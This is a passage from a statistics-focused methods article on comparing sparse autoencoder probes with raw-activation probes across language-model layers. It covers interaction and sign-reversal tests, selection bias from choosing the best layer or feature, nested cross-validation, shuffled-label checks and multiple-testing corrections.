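| Method by layer, all γ_l together | F = 15.2 on 4 and 20 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001 |
| Standard deviation between datasets, u_i | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation of remaining noise, e_il | 0.004 |

The first row repeats the result from averaging over layers, as it must when no cell is missing. The second row adds that the advantage of SAE features changes with depth by more than noise would produce. The last two rows show that most of the variation lies between datasets, which is why layers add little independent evidence. Without u_i, the model would treat the 30 cells as independent and halve the standard error of β.

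The p-value for the interaction rests on the assumption that the residual noise is no more similar at neighbouring layers than at distant ones, which is unlikely. Reducing the degrees of freedom can correct for this. The most cautious reduction, to 1 and 5, gives p = 0.011, so the interaction is still significant at the 0.05 level.

Carmichael's study has 119 probe scores, seven for each of 17 models, and the seven scores for a model differ only in the probe's random seed. An analysis that treated all 119 scores as independent found that scores changed with model size (F = 11.06, p about 0.001). Adding a random term for each model raised the p-value to 0.285. Carmichael rejects the first analysis as too liberal because scores from the same model share their data and layer.

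### A change in size or a change in sign

Doctors call a significant interaction quantitative when a treatment helps every group of patients but by different amounts, and qualitative when it helps one group but does nothing for another or harms it. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives tamoxifen as an example of a quantitative interaction. The drug helps patients with both main types of early breast cancer, but those with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours benefit more.

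For probes, a quantitative interaction would be an SAE advantage of 0.005 at early layers and 0.020 at late ones. An engineer should then use the SAE probe everywhere. If the advantage is −0.012 at early layers and +0.005 at late ones, the better method depends on the layer. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* addresses the same problem for drugs that may work differently in men and women. It uses an interaction term or a test of heterogeneity to detect any variation, and the Gail–Simon test to detect effects in opposite directions.

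### The Gail–Simon test

The null hypothesis of this test, published in 1985, is that the true effects in all groups are at least zero or that all are at most zero. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, give the version for two groups. Divide each estimated effect by its standard error to get z₁ and z₂. If they have the same sign, the statistic T is zero and there is no evidence of a reversal. Otherwise,

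T = min(z₁², z₂²) and p = ½ · P(χ² > T)

where χ² has one degree of freedom. The p-value is the one-sided p-value of the weaker effect. At the 5% level, the test requires opposite signs and both |z₁| and |z₂| above 1.64.

In the invented grid, the average difference is −0.0123 at layer 5 (z = −2.56) and +0.0053 at layer 19 (z = +1.12). The interaction is clear because in all six datasets SAE features do better relative to raw activations at layer 19 than at layer 5, by between 0.006 and 0.030. The evidence for a reversal is weak, since the gain at layer 19 is only about one standard error from zero (p = 0.13) and its sign depends heavily on which datasets the team chose.

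Hudson and Shojaie assume that the two groups are independent samples, as men and women in a trial would be, but two layers scored on the same datasets are not independent. In *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) show that the two-group test remains valid for any positive correlation between the estimates. They also show numerically that the 1.64 threshold holds down to a correlation of about −0.75, below which it rises towards 1.96. Layers scored on the same data will usually be positively correlated, but an analyst can create a strong negative correlation by accident. For example, if the analyst subtracts each dataset's average across two layers from its score at each layer, the two remainders are equal and opposite, so their correlation is −1.

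Positive correlation does reduce the power of the Gail–Simon test. Suppose the true advantage is two standard errors above zero at one layer and two below zero at the other. The test detects the reversal about 41% of the time if the estimates are independent, and about 30% of the time if their correlation is 0.8. The same correlation makes a test of the difference between the layers more powerful, and that test would almost never miss the difference. Even without correlation, the Gail–Simon test is conservative. Miller and colleagues calculate that when both true effects are zero, it rejects only a tenth as often as its nominal level allows. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes it as "not very powerful". Failing to find a reversal is therefore weak evidence that the sign stays the same.

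With more than two bins, the original test sums squared effects in a way that assumes the bins are independent. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) describes a more adaptable approach. One test is of the claim that SAE features are never worse than raw activations, and a second is of the claim that they are never better. Concluding that there is a reversal requires rejecting both claims. For five correlated depth bins, a safe way to run each test is to multiply the smallest one-sided p-value in that direction by five.

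The team should choose a test beforehand, because different tests can lead to different conclusions from the same data. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalyses data that Gail and Simon had analysed. The Gail-Simon test gives p = 0.088 and a newer test gives p = 0.040, so only the newer result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

A related claim, that SAE features help at late layers and make no difference at early ones, is harder to establish. Hudson and Shojaie explain that no amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero, so a likelihood ratio test can never establish this claim. They propose asking whether one effect is at least κ times as large as the other, where the researcher chooses κ (5, for example).

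### An average of zero that hides a reversal

The animal-naming study contains a reversal that an average over layers would erase. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two correlations in each fifth of the model was:

| Depth | Difference | F |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | +0.038 | 16.8 |
| Second | +0.026 | 4.1 |
| Third | +0.010 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | −0.012 | 0.6 |
| Last fifth | −0.062 | 21.5 |

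The five differences add up to exactly zero, so a test on the layer average would detect no effect, even though the effects at the two ends are among the clearest in the table. The square root of F gives the size of each effect in standard errors, which is 4.1 in the first fifth and 4.6 in the last, with opposite signs. Both pass the 1.64 threshold, and their p-values are below 0.001 even under the stricter rule for five bins. If these had been differences in AUC between SAE and raw probes, engineers who concluded from the average that the methods perform alike could have missed the gain at early layers or incurred the loss at late layers.

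The paper's significance tests do not reveal the reversal, because Leckie and colleagues predicted a negative difference and tested only for that. A one-sided test cannot distinguish a strong effect in the opposite direction from no effect, so the first fifth appears in their table with p = 1.00. Testing whether an SAE advantage changes sign requires a two-sided test in each bin.

A reversal can also depend on a setting. For Gemma 2 9B, all five differences were negative when the researchers counted the 25 most active words. When they counted only five, the differences for the first and last fifths became positive, at +0.033 and +0.064, while the middle three stayed near −0.06. The number of features k in an SAE probe could matter in the same way, so it is worth checking whether a reversal at k = 16 also appears at k = 128.

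### Layer patterns with other causes

Suppose the pattern across layers is real, and SAE features do best at layer 19. The model may represent the probed concepts most cleanly there, or layer 19 may happen to have the best SAE. Each layer has its own SAE because, according to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the distribution of the activations and the abstractness of their content change too much with depth for a single SAE to learn a coherent code for all layers. Sparsity is the easiest difference between these SAEs to check. If a public collection's SAE for layer 19 has twice as many active features as its SAE for layer 5, that alone could produce a better result at layer 19, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that denser SAEs gave better probes.

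SAEs with matched sparsity can still differ from layer to layer. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with about 64 active features per token at two further layers of each of their eight models. Across the 16 combinations of model and layer, SAEs that differed only in their training seed shared between 6% and 71% of their features, so the seed may affect probe results more at some layers than at others.

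In some layers, the share of variance an SAE reconstructs is a poor guide to what it preserves. Where massive activations dominate, an SAE could reconstruct their single direction, lose everything else and still score close to 100%. A concept can also lie in a direction with little variance, which training for reconstruction does little to preserve. Carmichael suggests that this is why a probe on 24,576 SAE features of GPT-2 scored 0.255, while the raw probe scored 0.288. The ten directions of greatest variance captured only 3.7% of the raw probe's direction.

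Which layers look good can also depend on how SAE quality is measured. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe SAE features, tested its descriptions at five depths of Gemma 2 9B. All three of its scores peaked at layer 12 and dipped at layer 20, the layer Kantamneni and colleagues used for their main comparison. From layer 29 to layer 37, the score for predicting which inputs activate a feature stayed high, while the score for predicting the feature's effect on the output fell to its lowest point. These scores measure how well a feature can be put into words, which may not match how useful it is to a probe.

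Variation in the raw probe can also make SAE features look better at some layers than at others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) probes layers 20 and 31 of a model for whether a question is answerable, and retrains the raw probe on ten different splits of the training data. The raw probe's performance on other datasets varied strongly between splits. If a layer sweep uses only one split, SAE features might appear to outperform the raw probe at a layer only because that split produced a poor raw probe there.

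If each layer has only one SAE, the mixed model cannot separate the effects of sparsity or reconstruction quality from that of the layer, even with these variables added, because their values are the same for every dataset at that layer. Researchers need several SAEs per layer, which Gemma Scope provides for many layers. They can then compare layers at similar sparsity, and SAEs of different sparsity within a layer.

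A third probe, trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, helps explain why the SAE probe does worse than the raw probe at a given layer. If the third probe does as badly as the SAE probe, the SAE has probably discarded the relevant information there. If it does as well as the raw probe, the reconstruction has kept the information, and the more likely cause is that the SAE probe uses only k features.

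## Reporting the best layer or the best feature

If a report gives only the layer where SAE features did best in a sweep, that layer's score is usually too high, even when each score in the sweep is unbiased on its own. A layer ranks first partly because it is good and partly because noise raised its score, and the noise will be different on new data. Statisticians call this inflation selection bias. It also arises when researchers search thousands of SAE features for the one that best predicts a label.

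### The size of the bias

Suppose an SAE probe has a true AUC of 0.90 at all 26 layers of a model, and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.02. The 26 scores will average about 0.90, but the highest will nearly always be above that. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score exceeds the true value on average by

σ · m_L

where σ is the standard error and m_L is the expected maximum of L draws from a standard normal distribution. For 26 layers m_L is 1.98, so the best layer will look about 0.04 too good, with a score of about 0.94.

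In a real sweep the errors are correlated, which reduces the bias. Luck that all layers share does not affect which layer wins, so only the luck specific to each layer inflates the maximum. If ρ is the correlation between layers,

expected bias = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_L

With ρ = 0.8, the best of the 26 layers looks about 0.018 too good.

Researchers often use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln L), which is an upper bound on the bias. For 26 layers and σ = 0.02, it gives 0.051, which is about 30% higher than the actual bias if the errors are independent and nearly three times the actual bias if their correlation is 0.8. The table shows the bias for other numbers of layers with the same σ.

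| Layers searched | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 | Bound σ√(2 ln L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 26 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| 80 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.059 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of layers, so probing 5 layers instead of 26 removes less than half of it. Making the test set four times as large halves every bias in the table.

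These figures assume that all layers are equally good, which is the worst case. With two equally good layers and independent errors, the bias is 0.011. If one of them is truly better by 0.05, it will nearly always score higher, and the bias falls below 0.001. But neighbouring layers often have almost the same true score, so in most sweeps several layers could score highest.

The formula also applies to paired differences. In the invented grid from the background section, SAE features lead by 0.005 on average at layer 19, the best of five layers. The standard error there is about 0.005, and the correlation between layers is about 0.85. If the two methods were equally good at every layer, picking the best layer would still produce an average lead of about 0.002.

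### Measurements of the bias

The largest published estimates come from models of brain activity. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, trained probes on the internal stages of six neural networks that process EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. They used three datasets and tested each network both trained and with random weights, for 36 cells in all. In each cell they computed

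selection penalty = highest test score at any stage − test score of the stage that did best on validation data

The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one cell. It was largest where test data were scarce, averaging 0.075 on a dataset with 159 test recordings from four people, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on datasets with 1,152 and 2,600.

Choosing by test score also distorted the study's main comparison, between probes on intermediate stages and probes on the network's final output. The output is one of the candidates, so the stage with the highest test score can never do worse than the output. In 9 of the 36 cells, an intermediate stage appeared better under this rule but fell more than 0.01 below the output when Jeon and colleagues chose the stage on validation data. An intermediate stage kept a clear advantage in 11 cells.

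The penalty reflects luck, but it also includes the loss from choosing a poor stage on the validation data. For one network on the smallest dataset, the apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139, because the 157 validation recordings favoured a stage that did badly on the test set. This doesn't mean that a reported score for the output stage would have been 0.139 too high. The penalty does show how much a researcher who picks by test score can overstate the result a practitioner would get, since the practitioner has to pick in advance.

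Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a much smaller bias in their own AutoML system, which automatically tries many models and settings on a dataset. The system scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best. To measure the bias, they ran new searches and recorded each candidate's validation and test scores. After about 80 candidates, the best test accuracy was on average 0.27 percentage points higher than the test accuracy of the candidate with the best validation score. The bound σ√(2 ln L), where L is the number of candidates, predicted 1.30 points, about five times as much.

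They attribute the gap mainly to shared test rows. An easy test set raises every candidate's score, so its effect cancels out when candidates are compared, as does luck shared across layers. For this alone to explain the gap, the candidates' errors would need a correlation above 0.9. Part of the gap arises because the bound measures how far the maximum exceeds the average of equally good candidates, while the measurement compares the maximum with a candidate already chosen well on validation data. On two-thirds of the datasets, the same candidate scored best on validation and test data, so the bias was exactly zero. On one dataset it was 3.25 points.

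Small biases can still change a win rate. Zhang and Zhao's system originally appeared to beat two established rivals on 59.4% of the datasets they later re-ran, but this fell to 34.3% after they corrected the experiment. Selection on test data explains only a small part of the fall. When they scored the same searches both ways, choosing on validation data instead of test data lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, from 37.5% to 32.7%. They attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time, since their system had used a median of 120 seconds per dataset and its rivals 62 and 70. They inferred this largely by ruling out other causes, and an earlier 30-second experiment does not fit this explanation well, because their system beat one of the rivals on 78.4% of datasets even though the median times were nearly equal.

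Measurements on language models are closer to the AutoML result. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 16 models. Depending on the task, the best of 12 layers was 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate than a layer they chose without the test fold. With 800 examples per task, the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 0.018, so the formula for correlated layers predicts a bias of up to 0.013 at ρ = 0.8. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which detects false statements by combining several layers, reports a bias of at most 0.010.

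Carmichael, whose best layers were nearly tied, chose each model's layer in two stages. A first sweep with one probe seed picked up to five candidate layers, which were then compared using seven new seeds. The new seeds removed the advantage of a lucky probe initialization, but every probe was scored on the same validation text, so a layer could still win because it happened to suit that text. On separate test text, scores were lower for 9 of 12 models. The average absolute change was 4.3%, and the largest change was a fall from 0.275 to 0.236. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but the test text may also be harder, and if rises and falls were equally likely, at least nine of 12 scores would fall about 7% of the time.

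The reassuring cross-validation result in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is little evidence of how much the choice of layer inflated the scores. Cho, Wu and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an answer is correct, at the best layer of each of 11 models. They then used nested cross-validation, which keeps selection and testing apart, and reported a bias of +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another. The main text describes this as a check on the choice of both layer and dimension (the number of directions to which they compressed the activations). But the appendix lists only the ten dimensions as options, so the layer was apparently fixed beforehand. The comparison was also with a fixed dimension of eight, not with the best-scoring one. A fixed setting can do better or worse than a selected one, which would explain the negative "bias".

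### When one method has more options

If a paper reports each method at its own best layer from the same sweep, both scores are too high by a similar amount, so most of the bias cancels in the difference. This cancellation fails when one method has more options. An SAE probe can vary in layer, width, sparsity and number of features k, while a raw probe of a given type varies mainly in layer and regularisation. Choosing the best configuration by test score then favours the SAE probe.

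Suppose a team tries one raw probe at each of 26 layers, and at each layer also tries SAE probes with two widths and three values of k. That makes 26 raw candidates and 156 SAE candidates. If all 182 are equally good, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, the best SAE probe would beat the best raw probe by chance on 156/182, or 86%, of datasets. Its average lead would be only about 0.006 in AUC if each AUC estimate had a standard error of 0.02 and the errors had a correlation of 0.8. SAE probes at the same layer resemble one another more than this assumes, so the larger search would give less of an advantage in practice.

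Zhang and Zhao once compared the best of many candidates with the best of a few, without noticing the problem. Their search beat the best model from a fixed starting pool on 87.8% of 1,635 datasets. The search tried a median of 48 candidates, while the pool held at most 12, and they reported the best test score for each. If all 60 candidates had been equally good, the search would have won on 80% of datasets (48/60) by luck, so the high win rate was weak evidence that the search worked.

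Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features often outperform raw activations at detecting toxic or harmful text. For each Gemma 2 model, they tried SAE probes at three layers, with two widths and three pooling methods, and with or without reducing each feature to on or off, which allows up to 36 combinations. They chose a default configuration after comparing the cross-validated scores. The baseline was the best raw-activation score for each task, so it also benefited from selection, but it did not vary in width, pooling or on-off coding.

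The difference in pooling is a more serious problem than the number of options. The favoured SAE probe summed features over all tokens, while the raw probe used only the last token. The study of 113 datasets found that a raw probe can make up much of an SAE probe's apparent lead once it also uses the whole text. A fair test would give both methods the same pooling options before equalising anything else.

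Two methods can use the same selection procedure but search different numbers of candidates. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses labels to select one raw coordinate or one SAE feature as a detector, following the same procedure for both. The raw coordinate had the higher AUC in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. However, each SAE had 1,024 features to choose from, while the number of raw coordinates depended on how many the study had retained. The 18 results are also not independent, because they include only nine different raw scores, each compared with SAEs at two sparsity levels.

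### The best of thousands of features

A search over features has far more candidates than a search over layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 SAE features across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 at each layer. Even if none of them were related to the label, some would appear to predict it by chance.

For an uninformative score that takes continuous values, the standard error of the AUC is

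σ₀ = √( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) )

With 50 positives and 50 negatives this is 0.058. The expected maximum of 16,384 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.97, so the best feature would reach an AUC of about

0.5 + 0.058 × 3.97 = 0.73

A reader who saw only this feature might think the SAE had found a moderately good detector. Searching all 26 layers would raise the figure to about 0.77. With 500 examples of each class, the best of 16,384 features would reach only 0.57. Adding examples therefore helps much more than using a smaller SAE would.

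SAE features are neither continuous nor independent. Most are zero on any given text, so many pairs of texts are tied, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5. If a feature is either on or off,

AUC = 0.5 + (share of positives with the feature on − share of negatives with the feature on) / 2

A feature that is on in 1% of texts will be on in about one of the 100 examples, and each positive example where it is on adds only 0.01 to the AUC. With 16,384 independent such features, the best would typically be on in about five positives and no negatives by chance, for an AUC of 0.55. If every feature were on in 10% of texts, the best would reach about 0.62.

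The right figure for a real SAE depends on how often its features are active in the probe's input. An SAE with 16,384 features and about 100 active per token has an average activation rate of 0.6% when the probe uses a single token. Pooling over a long text raises the rate, because a feature needs to be active on only one of the tokens. Some features are active much more often than average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features active on more than 10% of tokens, which can match a label more closely by chance. Features that respond to similar things reduce the number of independent candidates, which lowers the maximum.

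Having more candidates gives SAE features more chances than raw coordinates to score well by luck, but sparsity can reverse this advantage. GPT-2 small has 768 raw coordinates, and a common SAE for it has 24,576 features. If all of them were continuous, independent and uninformative, the best raw coordinate would reach an AUC of 0.68 on 100 examples, and the best SAE feature would reach 0.74. But if each SAE feature is active in only 1% of texts, the best one will stay near 0.55, well below the best raw coordinate.

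These figures apply when researchers select a feature and score it on the same examples. On new examples, an uninformative feature scores 0.5 on average, however well it did in the search. The same mistake can be harder to spot in cross-validation. If researchers rank the features on all the examples before splitting the data into folds, the test folds influence the choice of feature.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) may contain an example. It predicts when GPT-2 small will fail to work out which person a sentence refers to, using one fixed ranking of the SAE features by how strongly they differ between failures and successes. If that ranking included the test examples, the scores for the selected features are too high. The best single feature reached an AUC of 0.839 and the best 100 reached 0.927, compared with 0.929 for the raw activations. A leak would have helped the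 SAE probes, so it cannot explain why these small sets of features scored lower than the raw activations. The SAE probe with all 24,576 features involved no selection and reached 0.933, which is higher than the raw activations by an amount well within the noise.

A probe on randomly chosen features is another useful baseline. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 random active features as well as on 20 selected ones. If the random set does nearly as well on test data, the label is probably spread over many features, and the selected ones don't warrant a special interpretation.

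### Choosing on separate data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, the SAE and the features on validation examples and report the score on separate test examples, as in the "quiver of arrows" method. Selection still inflates the winner's validation score, but not its test score, because the test examples played no part in the choice.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids selection bias by choosing among 32 layers with cross-validation on the training data, without using its evaluation sets. It chooses the layer using a simple probe that classifies along the line between the two class averages, then trains five kinds of probe at that layer. A comparison of SAE and raw probes would need to choose a layer separately for each method, because otherwise it would favour the method used to choose the layer.

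The validation examples should also come from data that a practitioner would have. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical questions in textbook language and tests them on other styles of writing. Choosing the layer with the best test score for each style gave an average AUC loss of 0.095, while choosing one layer on textbook questions alone gave a loss of 0.160. Some of this difference may be real, since different layers may suit different styles. But someone who has only textbook questions cannot tell which layer suits another style, so 0.160 is the loss to expect in use.

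Selecting on validation data removes the bias but adds some noise. In one comparison by Jeon and colleagues, trained weights outperformed random ones by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in another, because several stages had nearly the same validation score and the two runs picked different ones. When a validation set is as small as theirs, it helps to publish the results for every layer alongside the selected one.

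### Nested cross-validation

When there are too few examples for separate validation and test sets, nested cross-validation lets every example serve both purposes at different times:

1. Split the examples into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining examples, run an ordinary cross-validation for every candidate layer and setting.
3. Retrain the winner on all of these remaining examples and score it once on the fold set aside.
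4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a version of nested cross-validation with 50 random splits in place of outer folds. The probe predicts, before a model writes any code, whether its first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass the tests. Eight candidate layers and five regularisation strengths give 40 combinations. With five inner folds, each split takes 200 training runs to choose a combination and one more to retrain the best one, or about 10,000 runs in total. This is practical because logistic regression trains quickly.

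The average test AUC was 0.881. The eight layers had nearly equal cross-validated scores, between 0.873 and 0.878, so the choice of layer was unstable. Layer 30 scored highest in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and each of the other five in at least two. The 0.881 is therefore a score for the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe there, not for layer 30, and the counts are poor evidence that layer 30 is better than the others.

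Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008 around the average. Like a t-test over folds, this interval treats the 50 splits as independent, although they reuse the same 444 tasks. Hanley and McNeil's formula, with 178 successes and 266 failures, puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at about ±0.035.

A comparison of SAE and raw probes should run a separate inner selection for each method on the same outer folds, then take the paired difference from the outer scores. Every step that uses labels belongs inside the loop, including ranking SAE features by the gap between classes. Acharya and colleagues followed this principle by choosing each test fold's layer using only the other folds. They also probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, whatever its depth. Probing every second layer would have given deeper models more layers to choose from, which could have distorted the comparison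 of small and large models.

### Equal searches and shuffled labels

Clean test data correct for lucky selection, but a larger search can still give one method a real advantage. A team that tries 156 SAE probes and 26 raw probes will probably tune the SAE probe better, and that improvement will carry over to new data. To learn whether SAE features are the better input, the team should search similarly for both methods, for example by also varying the raw probe's regularisation, pooling and type of classifier. It should also report how many candidates it tried for each, as Zhang and Zhao recommend. Equal numbers are only a rough guide, since ten SAEs that differ slightly in sparsity offer less variety than ten different classifiers.

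A shuffled-label run can reveal bias in a pipeline that is too complicated to analyse. Researchers assign the labels to the examples at random, which destroys any real relationship between them, and repeat the entire analysis, from ranking features to choosing the layer. Over many runs, an unbiased pipeline will average an AUC of 0.5. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports 0.500 ± 0.003 in a check with random labels. With shuffled labels, a pipeline that reported the best of 26 layers on 50 positive and 50 negative test examples would average about 0.55 if the correlation between layers were 0.8. If texts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one email, all the texts in a group should receive the same shuffled label.

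The spread of the shuffled results also gives a p-value. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a simple baseline could recognise emotions from EEG recordings by retraining it 500 times on shuffled labels. None of the shuffled runs matched the real score, so the p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002.

The shuffled-label run should cover both SAE features and raw activations. If the average AUC on shuffled labels is 0.58 for the SAE search and 0.55 for the raw search, chance adds 0.03 more to the SAE result. That difference overstates the effect for good probes, because AUC is noisier near 0.5 than near 0.9.

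Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe predicts better than chance, which is rarely in doubt when both methods score 0.9. To test whether the SAE probe's lead at its best layer could be due to chance, the team can use the sign-flip test from the previous section, with the largest lead at any layer as the statistic.

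## Correcting for many tests across layers

To find the layers where SAE features help, a team may run a separate test at each layer. If the two methods are equally good everywhere and the tests are independent, 26 tests at the 5% level have a 74% chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of producing at least one false positive. If every pair of layers instead has a correlation of 0.8, that chance falls to about 24%. The average number of false positives is 1.3 in both cases, but correlated layers tend to produce them together, so most sets of 26 correlated tests have none and a few have many.

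Corrections for multiple tests limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests corrected together. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, with the share counted as zero when no result is significant.

### Four corrections on ten p-values

Suppose the team tests ten layers and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

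0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.09, 0.21, 0.44, 0.73

Six of them are below 0.05.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. The threshold here is 0.05/10, or 0.005, and only the smallest p-value passes. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this limits the family-wise error rate. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Each true null has a chance of at most 0.05/m of passing the threshold, so the chance that at least one passes cannot exceed the sum, m₀ × 0.05/m, which is at most 0.05. The proof does not require independent tests, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, write that the correction implicitly assumes them. The correction remains valid when tests are dependent, though it can be too strict.

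*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee with slightly looser thresholds:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m.
2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure, and treat that p-value and all larger ones as non-significant.

In the example, 0.001 is below its threshold of 0.005, but 0.008 is above its threshold of 0.0056, so again only one layer is significant. A second p-value of 0.0053 would have been significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Holm's procedure never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so it is the better default.

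The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × 0.05 / m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, and declares the k smallest significant. The thresholds for ten tests are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is just below its threshold of 0.025. The sixth and all later ones miss theirs, so five layers pass.

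The *Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure* divides each of these thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. The fifth threshold falls to 0.0085, and only the smallest p-value passes.

| Method | Layers that pass | Error rate it limits | Dependence it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | Each test's own | Any |
| Bonferroni | 1 | Family-wise | Any |
| Holm | 1 | Family-wise | Any |
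| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | False discovery | None, or certain positive kinds |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1 | False discovery | Any |

Results at different layers are usually positively correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg is proven to control the false discovery rate under some forms of positive dependence, but the proof does not cover two-sided tests in general. The 5% limit also applies to the average proportion of false positives over many studies, so a single study can exceed it. All five of these layers could be false positives, since false positives tend to occur together when layers are correlated.

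With Benjamini–Hochberg, very clear results at some layers also make it easier for weaker results at others to reach significance. Suppose the SAE probe loses at the three layers with the smallest p-values and wins at the next two, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.024. Those wins are significant partly because of the losses. Without the three losing layers, none of the remaining seven results would be significant. A family-wise correction is therefore better for claiming a win at a specific layer.

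A layer that passes any of these corrections is not necessarily better than one that fails. Under Holm's procedure, the layer with p = 0.001 is significant and the one with p = 0.008 is not. Their results are 3.3 and 2.7 standard errors from zero. Even if the two results have a correlation of 0.8, the gap between them is only about one standard error of that gap.

### Testing the largest result

Unlike the four procedures, which use only the p-values, a permutation test can account for how strongly the layers are correlated. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on the analysis of brain scans, explains the reasoning. A family of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic passes the threshold, so it is enough to know how large the maximum gets by chance.

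For a grid of paired differences, the maximum-statistic test uses the row-wise sign flips described earlier. For each pattern of signs, the team computes a statistic at every layer, such as the t-value across datasets, and records only the largest absolute value. A layer's corrected p-value is the share of patterns, including the observed one, whose largest value is at least as large as the absolute value of that layer's observed statistic.

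If the test statistic is the average difference, layer 5 has the most extreme value in the invented grid, −0.0123. Some layer's average is at least that far from zero in 4 of the 64 sign patterns, so layer 5's corrected p-value is 0.06. Layer 19, where the SAE probe leads by 0.0053, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.375. Counting the patterns in which any layer reaches 0.0053 raises it to 0.75. Using averages makes the correction stricter for layer 19 because the differences vary most at layer 5, which often sets the maximum. Using t-values, which divide each average by its layer's standard error, gives noisy layers less influence.

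Westfall and Young introduced this permutation-based correction. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, distinguish two guarantees. Weak control limits false positives only when no layer has a real difference, while strong control limits them regardless of which layers, if any, have one. A team needs strong control if it wants to name specific layers. The method provides it if real differences at some layers don't change the joint distribution of the statistics at the others. This assumption is reasonable when each layer's statistic uses only that layer's scores.

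Accounting for correlation between layers can save a good deal of power. With 26 layers and a correlation of 0.8, Bonferroni requires a result 3.10 standard errors from zero, while the maximum-statistic threshold is about 2.70, roughly the threshold for seven independent tests. The 26 layers count as only 1.2 independent layers when a team averages over them, but using that number to correct a search across layers would be a mistake. Dividing 0.05 by 1.2 would still give a false positive in about one sweep in five, because each layer's own noise cancels in an average but adds another chance of a false positive in a search.

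Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, for a very large number of tests, no other method with a single threshold does noticeably better if real effects are rare and the tests fall into many independent blocks. Neighbouring genes may meet these conditions better than the layers of one model do. But the limit on false positives does not depend on them.

### Eight datasets and 26 layers

With few datasets, the choice of correction can make it impossible for any result to be significant. Eight datasets have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs. If the SAE probe wins on all eight, only that pattern and its mirror image are as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. Bonferroni over 26 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0019, which a sign test, a Wilcoxon test or a sign-flip test on eight datasets can't reach, however large the differences are. Reaching it would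 take at least 11 datasets.

Holm's procedure has the same problem, because its first step uses the Bonferroni threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg could give a significant result only if at least five layers reached the minimum p-value of 0.0078, and Benjamini–Yekutieli only if at least 16 did. A t-test can give smaller p-values, but they depend heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

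The maximum-statistic test can still find a significant layer. Its smallest corrected p-value is also 0.0078, and a layer remains significant if at most 12 of the 256 patterns produce a maximum at least as large as the layer's observed statistic. If the layers were unrelated, each might reach its extreme under a different pair of patterns. With 26 layers, that could be as many as 52 patterns, which would give a corrected p-value of 0.20. When layers are strongly correlated, the same few patterns are extreme at most of them, so the correction raises the p-value much less.

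Meinshausen and colleagues note that this advantage is limited when p-values can take only certain values, because more tests then require a larger sample.

### Runs of adjacent layers

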